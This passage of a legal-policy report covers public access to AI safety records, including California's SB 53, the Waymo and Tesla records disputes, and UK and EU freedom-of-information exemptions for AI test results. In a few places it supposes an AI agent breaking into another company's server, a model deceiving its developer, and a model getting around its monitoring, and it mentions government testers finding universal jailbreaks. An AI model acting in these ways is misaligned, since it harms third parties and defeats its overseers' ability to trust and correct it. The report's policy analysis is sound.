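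SB 53 exempts incident reports from the CPRA but doesn't tell Cal OES to restrict who can read them. Cal OES is therefore probably allowed to publish an incident report, or at least its own account of what happened, if it leaves out trade secrets and anything else that another law protects. This reading is supported by the explicit secrecy rule for internal-use summaries, which lawmakers wrote in the same section and didn't extend to incident reports. A developer could still argue that the Legislature meant to keep incident reports confidential, because it listed the officials who may receive copies and required the annual report to be anonymous.

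If a model contributed to several deaths, Cal OES could refuse every request for the developer's report, but could also choose to tell the public what the report contained. It would have to be ready to give everyone the same access, because an agency that shows an exempt record to one member of the public generally gives up the exemption.

SB 53 again exempts employee reports from public disclosure without explicitly banning officials from releasing them. An older law requires the Attorney General to keep information from the whistleblower hotline confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and the employer. A report that reaches the office another way may lack that protection, although officials would have obvious reasons not to expose the employee.

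### Copies sent to other officials

The Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They don't need the developer's consent, and SB 53 doesn't require them to notify the developer.

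This provision does not mention internal-use summaries. Cal OES might argue that an official at another agency can have a "specific need to know", but the omission suggests that lawmakers wanted these summaries to stay within Cal OES. So if a summary described a danger that CAISI could help assess, Cal OES would have no clear authority to forward it.

The records law that applies to a copy depends on who receives it:

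- **Another state agency.** The CPRA applies, and the exemption should follow the copy, because SB 53 exempts the report no matter which agency holds it.
- **The Governor's office.** The CPRA applies here too, and it has a separate exemption for the Governor's correspondence.
- **The Legislature.** The CPRA doesn't cover the Legislature, which has its own open-records law. SB 53 doesn't mention that law, so lawmakers would have to justify withholding a copy under its terms, which include a similar balancing test.
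- **A federal agency.** FOIA applies. SB 53 is a state law, so the agency can't use it under Exemption 3 and would probably turn to Exemption 4.

A requester who learns that officials have forwarded a report may therefore have a better chance of getting it from the recipient than from Cal OES. It is hard to find out whether a report has been forwarded, but Cal OES's cover letter to a federal agency is not itself one of the exempt reports, so requesting such letters would be a sensible first step.

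### Other states' laws

New York's RAISE Act is the closest counterpart to SB 53. The version that California's committee staff compared with SB 53 in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there are no filings to request yet. New York's Freedom of Information Law will apply to any filing that the act doesn't itself exempt. That law protects a company's submissions if release would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position, which resembles the federal test that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019. A developer relying on New York's law would have to prove more than it would under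 Exemption 4.

Colorado's 2024 AI law treats records differently from SB 53, though it covers systems that help make decisions on matters such as jobs and loans rather than catastrophic risk. As passed, it let the state's attorney general demand documents from developers and exempted those documents from Colorado's open-records law. Developers could mark material as a trade secret, and handing over a privileged document didn't waive the privilege. SB 53 has no equivalent to either of these last two provisions. A developer might still want to mark its incident reports, because a copy could end up at a federal agency that looks for such markings when deciding whether to notify the company of a records request.

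### Has federal law overridden SB 53?

No federal law appears to have displaced SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. California is still carrying out the law and adding to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report on that work, treats the state's choices as important for AI policy well beyond California.

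Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety rules after alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, the Governor of California announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If this work leads agencies to collect new kinds of safety documents, SB 53's exemption will not automatically cover them, because it lists only three kinds of report. Until the Legislature adds to the list, agencies would have to use the CPRA's general exemptions to withhold such documents.

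SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, which is one of two ways it yields to federal authority besides ordinary preemption. If a contract with CAISI barred a developer from revealing certain test results, the developer could argue that it is allowed to leave them out of its transparency report. It would have to show that it could not obey both the agreement and SB 53, and that the agreement is a contract, which is uncertain for a memorandum of understanding.

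Cal OES may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict and is intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option could comply with the state's reporting requirement by following the federal rule, even if that rule didn't require it to send California a report. A federal agency might then hold the only government copy, and a requester would have to seek it under FOIA.

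## What happened when driverless-car companies fought the release of safety records?

Two disputes over driverless cars are the closest real examples of AI companies resisting the release of safety information that a government holds. In 2022, in a suit that nobody opposed, Waymo persuaded a California judge to keep parts of its safety procedures secret while the case continued. In 2026 a federal judge let the government withhold Tesla's software versions and crash descriptions from the *Washington Post*, but left other parts of the dispute undecided. Weeks later, Tesla chose to publish previously secret descriptions of its robotaxis' crashes.

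### How California came to allow these suits

The California Public Records Act (CPRA) lets a requester sue to get records, but it doesn't mention suits to keep them secret. In January 2012, a California appeals court became the first in the state to allow such a suit, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Court of Appeal Allows Reverse California Public Records Act Lawsuit*. Ari Marken, a mathematics teacher at Santa Monica High School, brought the suit.

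In October 2008 a student's mother complained about Marken. The school district put him on leave for a month while it investigated, then reprimanded him in writing for breaking its sexual harassment policy. Two years later Michael Chwe, a parent in the district, requested the records. The district planned to release them, and Marken sued.

Marken asked for a writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body obey the law. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu USD*, the California Court of Appeal accepted that he could use one to challenge a release, because a court can stop an agency from making a disclosure that the law forbids. Marken still lost because no law forbade this release. The district had found the complaint well founded and disciplined him, and the public's interest in how the district had responded outweighed his privacy.

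A company that sues under *Marken* therefore has to prove that the law forbids disclosure, not just that the agency could have refused. The CPRA's exemptions usually let the agency choose whether to disclose, so the company needs another law that removes that choice, as the Trade Secrets Act can in a federal case. The most likely one is the trade-secret privilege in California's Evidence Code, which lets the owner of a secret "prevent another from disclosing it".

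These suits can leave out the person who requested the records. The company sues the agency, and a requester who wants to defend the release has to ask to join. Chwe tried to join Marken's case, but the trial judge refused.

Joining such a lawsuit can also be expensive. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *How reverse CPRA lawsuits harm the public’s right to know* describes how Los Angeles's water department tried to stop a regional water district from giving unredacted records to the *San Diego Union-Tribune*. The trial judge ordered the records released but awarded the newspaper only part of its legal fees. The newspaper appealed and asked the higher court to reconsider *Marken*.

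### Waymo's application for a permit

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in early 2021 for a permit to deploy its cars on public roads. It marked the application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions confidential. Later that year, someone who has not been publicly identified requested all of these records, according to Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*.

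The DMV told Waymo about the request on October 18 and let the company propose redactions. The requester challenged some of them. Waymo gave up a few on January 20, 2022, but insisted on the rest. The DMV replied that it would release everything unredacted unless Waymo got a court order.

The disputed passages covered how the cars deal with emergencies, when they hand control back to a human, and how Waymo reviews the events leading up to a collision. Others concerned limits on where the cars could drive, such as on curves and steep hills, as Kennedy noted in the University of Richmond's law and technology journal. The headline of CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) is a little misleading, because the suit was mainly about plans and procedures. The disputed material is more comparable to an AI developer's pre-release assessment than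 to an incident report, because Waymo was telling officials what its product could safely do, and what would happen when it couldn't cope, before they let it onto the market.

Waymo argued that the procedures in the records were trade secrets that had taken years to develop, and that releasing them would show competitors how it designed and ran its cars. On January 31 a judge temporarily blocked the release. Two weeks later the DMV told the court it would not oppose a longer-lasting order, and the requester never appeared in court.

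In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Sacramento County Superior Court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction in a tentative ruling for the February 22 hearing. She rated Waymo's chance of eventually winning as "very high" because the company had filed detailed statements justifying its redactions. Nobody had given her evidence of fraud or injustice, either of which would have defeated the trade-secret privilege. Nobody had told her the information was urgent either, so she saw no harm in making the requester wait.

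This is weak evidence of how a contested case would turn out. Chang's ruling did not go through the redactions one by one or cite *Marken*. A requester with a lawyer could have asked why a car's trouble with steep hills was a trade secret rather than a fact about a product that anyone might meet on the street, and could have argued that it was unjust to hide emergency procedures from people who share the road with the cars.

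An AI developer could still copy Waymo's approach. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* presents the case as a model for companies that submit sensitive information to state agencies. Waymo had marked its documents from the start, conceded the redactions it cared about least, and explained the others in sworn statements. The agency's willingness to wait for a court's decision also helped Waymo.

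The preliminary injunction kept the passages from the requester until the court could decide the case, but it did not settle whether they were trade secrets. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* reported that Waymo had won the case, though no final judgment appears to have become public.

### The *Washington Post*'s request for crash data

Federal rules on driverless cars are more open in one respect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report less serious robotaxi crashes monthly. The fine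 for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three parts of a report:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions it is built for;
- the narrative, a written description of the crash.

For everything else, NHTSA told companies that it intended to publish what they sent and gave "no assurance" of secrecy. It cited *Argus Leader*, in which the Supreme Court left open whether the government must promise secrecy for information to be exempt. Some courts have since held that no promise is necessary, so NHTSA's other reason may be more important. It pointed out that the public can already get most of this kind of information from the police and crash databases.

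The *Post* sued NHTSA in May 2024, according to the docket on Law360. It wanted the agency's data on cars with driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed but need a human driver to pay attention. NHTSA had withheld the three kinds of information under Exemption 4, and exact crash locations under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy.

Tesla joined the agency in defending the secrecy. In June 2025 its lawyers argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, as Hurd reported in *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (2025). Competitors would normally have to spend a lot of money to learn what Tesla had learned from its own cars.

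Tesla also claimed "disparagement harm", arguing that competitors might draw false conclusions from its crash reports and use those conclusions to promote their own cars. Companies write these reports early, sometimes before they know what went wrong. This second argument is more troubling for requesters, since almost any bad safety record could help a competitor's advertising. A requester could reply that NHTSA could publish the reports with a warning that they are preliminary. According to NHTSA's description of the program, companies also have to send an update within a month if they learn something materially new about the narrative or certain other fields.

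On March 25, 2026, the judge let the versions and narratives stay secret. The judge was not convinced that releasing the operating-domain data would harm Tesla, but left that question open.

According to FOIA Advisor, the judge asked how Tesla itself treated the information, not how the industry as a whole treated it. An AI developer that keeps a type of result secret could therefore keep that information exempt from release even if all its competitors publish theirs. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's practice of "routinely" granting Tesla's requests for confidentiality, which had given the company reason to rely on that practice. If CAISI accepts every confidentiality label that developers put on their documents, it may likewise strengthen their position in later lawsuits.

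The *Post* did better on the crash locations. The judge thought the privacy interest was slight, because the spreadsheet didn't identify anyone by itself, but wanted more information before weighing it against the public interest. The March ruling therefore left the question open almost two years after the newspaper sued, and no later ruling appears to be public.

### The crash descriptions that Tesla released itself

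Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, Texas, and had been redacting the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports. Other operators, including Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, had published detailed accounts. In February, Fortune (2026) contrasted Tesla's robotaxi record with Waymo's much better one and noted that Tesla had withheld the crash details as confidential.

In May Tesla filed new versions of the reports with the narratives unredacted. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces them all. The reports cover July 2025 to March 2026, so they are not the records the *Post* had sued for, and the March ruling did not require Tesla to release them.

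Most of the narratives were less damaging than might be expected, given the secrecy. In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In one of these, a pedicab rider clipped the car's mirror at a red light. Other narratives described mistakes by the system, which backed into an electrical pole and scraped a parked tow truck.

The two most revealing narratives describe crashes in which a remote human operator was driving. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that had stopped and would not continue, and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, an operator drove another car into a construction barricade. Both reports list the automated system as engaged, which is consistent with NHTSA's 30-second rule. Without the narratives, a researcher counting crashes would probably have blamed the software instead of the operators.

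That supports the concern in Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which told the agency that narratives can help researchers understand how a crash happened. It also weakens Tesla's claim that releasing the narratives would be harmful, although nine months of robotaxi reports may reveal less to a competitor than years of data from customers' cars. Tesla would now find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps robotaxi narratives private.

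Tesla still seeks confidentiality for the records behind its crash reports. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter dated March 9, it asked NHTSA not to disclose the company's answers to questions about eight incidents. It said disclosure would reveal how its software works, what data its cars record, and how its staff investigate crashes. An AI developer could similarly publish a short account of an incident while withholding the logs and the internal investigation.

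### The equivalent parts of an AI report

Each of the disputed car records has a rough equivalent in an AI incident report or a capability assessment.

| Car record | What the public could learn from it | AI equivalent | Result for the car company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating limits | Whether the system was working in conditions it could handle | A model's permitted uses, and whether it stayed within them | Waymo's stayed secret under the injunction; Tesla's are unresolved |
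| Software version | Whether an update fixed a problem or caused one | The exact version of a model and its safeguards | Tesla's stayed secret |
| Incident narrative | What happened, and whether a person or the system caused it | A description of what the model did and who had instructed it | Withheld from the *Post*; Tesla later released 17 from its robotaxis |
| Emergency procedures | What happens when the system can't cope | Rules for shutting a model down or requiring human approval | Waymo's stayed secret under the injunction |

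"Operating limits" meant different things in the two cases. Waymo was withholding a description of the limits, while the NHTSA form records only whether a car was inside them when it crashed. A competitor would learn much less from the form. An AI developer would similarly have a stronger case for withholding a detailed list of the tasks its model fails at than the fact that a model went beyond its permitted use.

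The software version may matter even more for AI models than for cars. A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its public name, so an outsider who knows only the name can't tell whether the flaw behind an incident is still there. The Tesla ruling suggests that a developer could keep the precise version secret if it showed how competitors would use that information to track its progress, but it could hardly withhold the name of a public model.

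The narrative is probably the most valuable part of an AI incident report too. If an AI agent breaks into another company's server, it matters a great deal whether a user told it to, a tester was trying to provoke it, or it did so while doing an ordinary task. A form that records only a date and a category might not distinguish between these cases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Car crashes usually happen in public. Other drivers see them, the police may write reports, and a journalist can look for witnesses, so NHTSA could say that most of the information was already available. Officials would have more trouble making that argument about a model that deceives its developer on the company's own computers, because the deception may leave no evidence outside the company. A requester would then have no way to check the developer's account without the government's records.

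The public also had much more information to begin with. Even when Tesla redacted every robotaxi narrative, anyone could still count the crashes and see how badly people were hurt. NHTSA can require that much disclosure because it has the power to demand the reports. CAISI relies on developers to share material voluntarily, and SB 53 lets California withhold an entire incident report.

An AI developer would also have arguments that Tesla and Waymo lacked. An account of how a model got around its monitoring could help someone repeat the attack, whereas a report that a robotaxi hit a fence doesn't help anyone cause another crash. The federal government might also classify such an account, which was not an issue in either car case. These are reasons to remove the technical steps, but they would rarely justify withholding a narrative as general as the ones Tesla released.

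*Marken* could still matter under SB 53 if Cal OES decided to publish an incident report. SB 53's exemption probably wouldn't be enough to stop publication, so the developer would have to sue and identify trade secrets in the report, as Waymo did. The developer would have a harder time than Waymo if a requester disputed its trade-secret claims in court.

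## How would the same request fare in the United Kingdom?

British officials who want to keep commercial information secret usually have to show that secrecy serves the public better than release would. Exemption 4 requires no such comparison, so a requester could in principle get a document from the British government that they couldn't get from the American one. But most of what a developer hands over would probably also count as information given in confidence, which Parliament exempted without requiring that comparison.

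### What the AI Security Institute holds

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government before and after release, and developers take part voluntarily. It opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Developers have given the institute access to models, documentation, internal tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The institute's staff then produce their own findings. For example, they and CAISI attacked several versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards that work on almost any subject. The institute's files, like CAISI's, therefore contain both developers' secrets and the government's own results.

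The information the institute holds also depends on which developers cooperate. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September Anthropic reportedly didn't submit a later version, Mythos 5.1, for testing before launch.

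The institute is part of a government department, so the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* applies to its records. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Requests should now go to the Cabinet Office, though the institute's website still named DSIT at the end of November.

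### Absolute and qualified exemptions

If an absolute exemption covers the information, the department doesn't have to release it. The other exemptions are "qualified", which means the department can rely on them only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. If the two are equal, the department has to release the information.

| Section | What it protects | Type | What it could cover at the institute |
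| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | Information that came from, or relates to, the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies | Absolute | Work with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 24 | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Qualified | Findings about cyberattacks or weapons |
| 27 | Information whose release would harm foreign relations, or that another state supplied in confidence | Qualified | Results that CAISI sent |
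| 35 | Information about the development of government policy, and ministers' communications | Qualified | Advice to ministers about a model |
| 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a person could sue over | Absolute | A developer's documents |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm anyone's commercial interests | Qualified | Safeguard designs and unflattering test results |

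Section 43 is the nearest equivalent of Exemption 4, but it covers more. It can apply to information produced inside the government, such as scores that the institute's staff measured. It can also apply to information that isn't commercial in itself, such as a finding that a model can help build a weapon, if its release would be likely to drive customers away. The D.C. Circuit rejected this kind of reasoning in the execution-drug case. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, officials don't have to prove harm if the information is a trade secret. They must still weigh the public interest.

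Section 23 could exempt much of a cyber evaluation from disclosure, because it covers anything the National Cyber Security Centre supplied, even indirectly, however harmless it is. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which is on the section's list of security bodies. When the institute took its present name in 2025, the government planned for it to build on the centre's expertise, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

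Unlike Exemption 1, section 24 doesn't require officials to classify a document before withholding it. A certificate from a Cabinet minister or the Attorney General is conclusive evidence that national security requires secrecy, unless someone successfully appeals against it. The department must still weigh the public interest, but a requester would rarely win once a minister had signed a certificate.

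Section 27 matters because the British and American institutes test models together. If CAISI sent its results in confidence, the department could claim the exemption without showing that release would damage relations with the United States. That could block a UK request for the separate figures on American models behind the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

Under section 35, test scores are easier to get than advice. Once ministers have decided on a policy, its exemption for policymaking no longer covers the statistics that informed the decision. Officials must also consider the particular public interest in releasing the facts behind a decision.

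Three other qualified exemptions would suit an AI testing body. Section 22 covers information the department already planned to publish, if it is reasonable to make the requester wait. Section 22A covers continuing research that will lead to a published report, if early release would do harm. Section 38 covers information that would endanger someone's safety, so the department could use it to withhold unclassified working jailbreaks. CAISI has no such general exemption after the Supreme Court's *Milner* decision.

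### A request for one evaluation

Suppose the Cabinet Office receives a request on Monday, January 11, 2027, for the institute's evaluation of a named model that the developer hasn't released. It has to reply promptly, and no later than February 8, 20 working days after the request.

The department must first decide whether to confirm that the evaluation exists. The act gives requesters a right to know whether an authority holds the information, but each of the six exemptions in the table can also remove that right. The department would probably refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the evaluation. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security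 concerns, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

That refusal would be hard to defend after officials had talked about the test. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

If the department confirms it has the evaluation but withholds it, it must name the exemptions and explain why they apply. The department may take longer to weigh the public interest if it tells the requester by February 8 when it expects to decide. The Commissioner normally expects this to take no more than another 20 working days, which here would end on March 8. The requester has no right to a document-by-document list like a Vaughn index.

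The requester would next ask for an internal review, in which the department reconsiders its decision. If that fails, they can complain to the Information Commissioner for free. The Commissioner can demand to see the evaluation and order the department to release it. An American requester would normally have to sue to have the document read by someone outside the government who can order its release.

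Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and examine the evaluation in a session that excludes the requester. Later appeals are limited to points of law. A Cabinet minister can override an order to release information, but a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling about letters the future King Charles had written to ministers made that power much harder to use.

The developer has fewer guaranteed procedural protections than under the Commerce Department's rules. The act calls for a code of practice on consulting people whose interests a release may affect, but it doesn't give them a set number of days to object. A developer that learned of a planned release could ask a court for an injunction to prevent a breach of confidence.

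### When the public interest could decide the outcome

In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a council that owned an airport wanted to keep its terms with the airline Ryanair secret. The tribunal held that section 41 didn't apply because the two sides had agreed the terms, so the council hadn't "obtained" them from Ryanair. It accepted that disclosure could harm the council's commercial interests but decided that the public interest favored release.

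A requester could use the same argument to seek the institute's agreements with AI developers. In the United States, the terms of such agreements might fall outside Exemption 4 too, but if a court ruled that the exemption covered them, their importance to the public wouldn't help the requester.

Section 41 shouldn't cover the institute's own test results either, because its staff produced them. The department would have to weigh the public interest under section 43 or another qualified exemption. An American requester is in a slightly better position here, since Exemption 4 usually doesn't apply to the government's findings.

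In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Department for Business and Trade v Information Commissioner* that officials may add together the public interests behind several qualified exemptions when weighing them against the public interest in disclosure. The Cabinet Office could therefore combine a modest commercial harm with a modest risk to foreign relations, even if neither would justify secrecy alone.

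A developer's own assessment is much harder to get. Under the usual test for breach of confidence, from *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1969), the claimant must show that the information was confidential in nature, that the recipient received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret, and that it was used without authorization, usually to the claimant's detriment. An unpublished assessment that a developer sent to the institute under a nondisclosure agreement would almost certainly meet this test.

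The requester can still make one argument against the use of section 41, which is that the public interest justifies release. Such a release is not an actionable breach of confidence, so the department has to consider the public interest before it relies on the section. Under section 41 the department may withhold the information unless the case for disclosure is strong enough to defeat the duty of confidence, whereas under section 43 it must release the information unless the case for secrecy is stronger.

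The requester's best precedent is probably *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984). Two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police had leaked internal documents casting doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the *Daily Express* publish because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions, and it didn't require proof that the company had done anything wrong. An internal finding that a widely used AI model's safeguards don't work is a fairly similar secret.

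The department could reply that the institute already has the information and can press the developer to fix the problem. Courts have sometimes held that telling the proper authorities, rather than the press, was enough. The requester's case would also be weaker before the model's release, when the public can't yet use it, unless the danger came from the developer's internal use.

### Requests and rulings so far

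There appears to be no public record of a request for one of the institute's model evaluations, or of a ruling on such a request by the Commissioner or a tribunal. Departments don't publish all their replies, so requests may have been made.

The nearest examples concern a conference on AI safety frameworks that the institute planned to hold in San Francisco in November 2024. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) answered a September 20 request about the guests and the budget, and the department released part of the information a week later. On September 28 the requester asked about matters the department had left out, and DSIT released information on October 7, according to its *FOI2024-00441* (2024). Those replies were fast by American standards, but a guest list is much less sensitive than a model evaluation.

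DSIT has also persuaded the Commissioner to accept two of the exemptions it would probably have used for an evaluation. In case IC-374825-D9K4, decided on November 11, 2025, a requester wanted information about the 2024 general election, and DSIT relied on section 24, the national security exemption. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records that DSIT released more material during the investigation, but the Commissioner rejected the complaint about section 24.

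The other case, IC-357236-D1Q7, concerned ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. According to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner accepted the department's use of two exemptions on December 5, 2025: section 43, which protects commercial interests, and section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs. The public interest in a very large investment was therefore not enough to outweigh the commercial exemption.

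The Information Commissioner ruled against the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on February 27, 2026, in case IC-461317-D6S0, but only for missing the 20-day deadline. The ICO's decision, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), gave DSIT 30 days to answer.

A requester had more success against the tax authority, HMRC, which had refused to confirm whether it held information about its use of generative AI. The requester argued that taxpayers were losing trust after receiving strange letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning. The First-tier Tribunal found that the public interest outweighed HMRC's "speculative" predictions of harm, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. It ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information, and then either release it or claim another exemption.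 Requesters could cite the case when a public body refuses to confirm that an evaluation exists, but it concerned the government's own use of AI, not a company's secrets.

### The European Union's public-access regulation

The EU also holds information about AI tests. In September 2026 its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Regulation 1049/2001 governs public access to ENISA's documents.

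Under Article 4(2), an EU body must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This override applies to both a developer's documents and the agency's own findings. But the requester has to identify a specific public interest, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a general appeal to transparency isn't enough. EU law presumes an overriding interest for information about emissions into the environment, but has no similar presumption for information about dangerous AI models.

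A company also has to explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice let the agency release a clinical study report because the manufacturer hadn't done so. In *Seife v. FDA*, which concerned a drug for the same muscle disease, the American manufacturer did give such an explanation.

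## Does secrecy lead developers to share more, and what does it cost?

Developers give CAISI their assessments voluntarily, so a promise of secrecy probably makes some of them share more, though how much more is hard to say. The best recent test was a six-week lapse in a cybersecurity law's protections in 2025, but too many other things changed at the same time to isolate its effect. There is more testimony about the drawbacks of secrecy, but most of it concerns secret government rules rather than companies' secret test results.

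### Why developers might share less

A company that shares voluntarily can stop. CAISI depends on five developers for access to unreleased American models. If it released one company's assessment and that company then withdrew, the public would gain a single document, probably about an old model, while officials would lose early access to all of the company's later models. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry in *Critical Mass*, the case about voluntary nuclear safety reports. The risk of losing access is the best argument for a broad Exemption 4, because even someone who cared only about safety could accept it.

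Disclosure can also give a dangerous method to the wrong people. If an agency releases a working jailbreak under FOIA, it can't limit access to safety researchers, so criminals and competitors can read it too.

Fear of release may also change what companies write down. Suppose a developer's staff want to tell CAISI that they don't understand why a model deceived them. That sentence may be the most useful one in the document to officials, but also to a lawyer suing the company. If the company's lawyers expect the document to become public, they may cut the sentence or make it vague. This could happen even when the law requires a filing, because a government can make a company report an incident but can't easily make it speculate candidly about the cause. There was a hint of this after the cybersecurity law lapsed. The law firm Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025)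 advised clients to consider sharing only purely factual information, which would leave out this kind of judgment.

The officials, legislators and industry groups who make these arguments have mostly been defending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to El-Mallawany's statement to the court, a senior White House official told reporters in July 2026 that GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the act. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who sponsored a renewal bill with the Republican Mike Rounds, argued that the act let companies and agencies share information "before attacks spread", according to *Cyberthreat sharing law expires as government shuts down*. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, recalled that before 2015 companies' sharing groups often spent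 months, and sometimes years, debating antitrust agreements and privacy rules, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*.

All three were defending a package of protections, and Schwartz's examples were not about FOIA. The business groups that opposed SB 53 came closer to addressing AI assessments, but they feared break-ins at Cal OES, which an exemption from a records law cannot prevent.

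### What happened when the 2015 act lapsed

If companies share mainly because of the act's protections, sharing should have dropped sharply during the six-week lapse in autumn 2025.

Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the cybersecurity company SecurityScorecard, wrote that the sharing of indicators of compromise (such as malware signatures) by companies and agencies through formal channels fell by more than 70% after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA) expired. He made the claim in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, in which he argued for renewing the law. He attributed the figure to preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners but named no dataset.

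Others expected less trouble. According to MeriTalk, the security company Halcyon planned to keep sharing as though the protections still applied, and a former senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency predicted no immediate disruption. Bloomberg Government reported in *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) that the Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running.

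Even if the 70% figure is right, it is weak evidence about FOIA. The act's limits on FOIA disclosure lapsed along with its protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulators' use of the information, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explains. Executives were reconsidering what to share because they had lost liability protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*. Exemption 4 never lapsed, so agencies could still have withheld much of what companies told them in confidence.

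A government shutdown also began the day after the act expired. The cybersecurity agency expected only 889 of its 2,540 employees to keep working, according to iDrop News' *Government Shutdown Puts US Cybersecurity at Risk*. Any fall in sharing may have been partly because fewer people were available to receive and pass on the information.

The volume of sharing also varies widely when the law stays the same. The table, based on the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), shows what passed through the government's automated sharing program in five years when the act was fully in force.

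| Year | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants from outside the federal government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The 92% fall in 2022 came largely from one federal agency that stopped contributing, and the recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. A 70% drop over six weeks could therefore reflect a single contributor's decision. The number of outside participants also fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, so the act's protections, which covered all of them, were not enough to keep most of them in the program. The inspector general blamed the agency's poor outreach.

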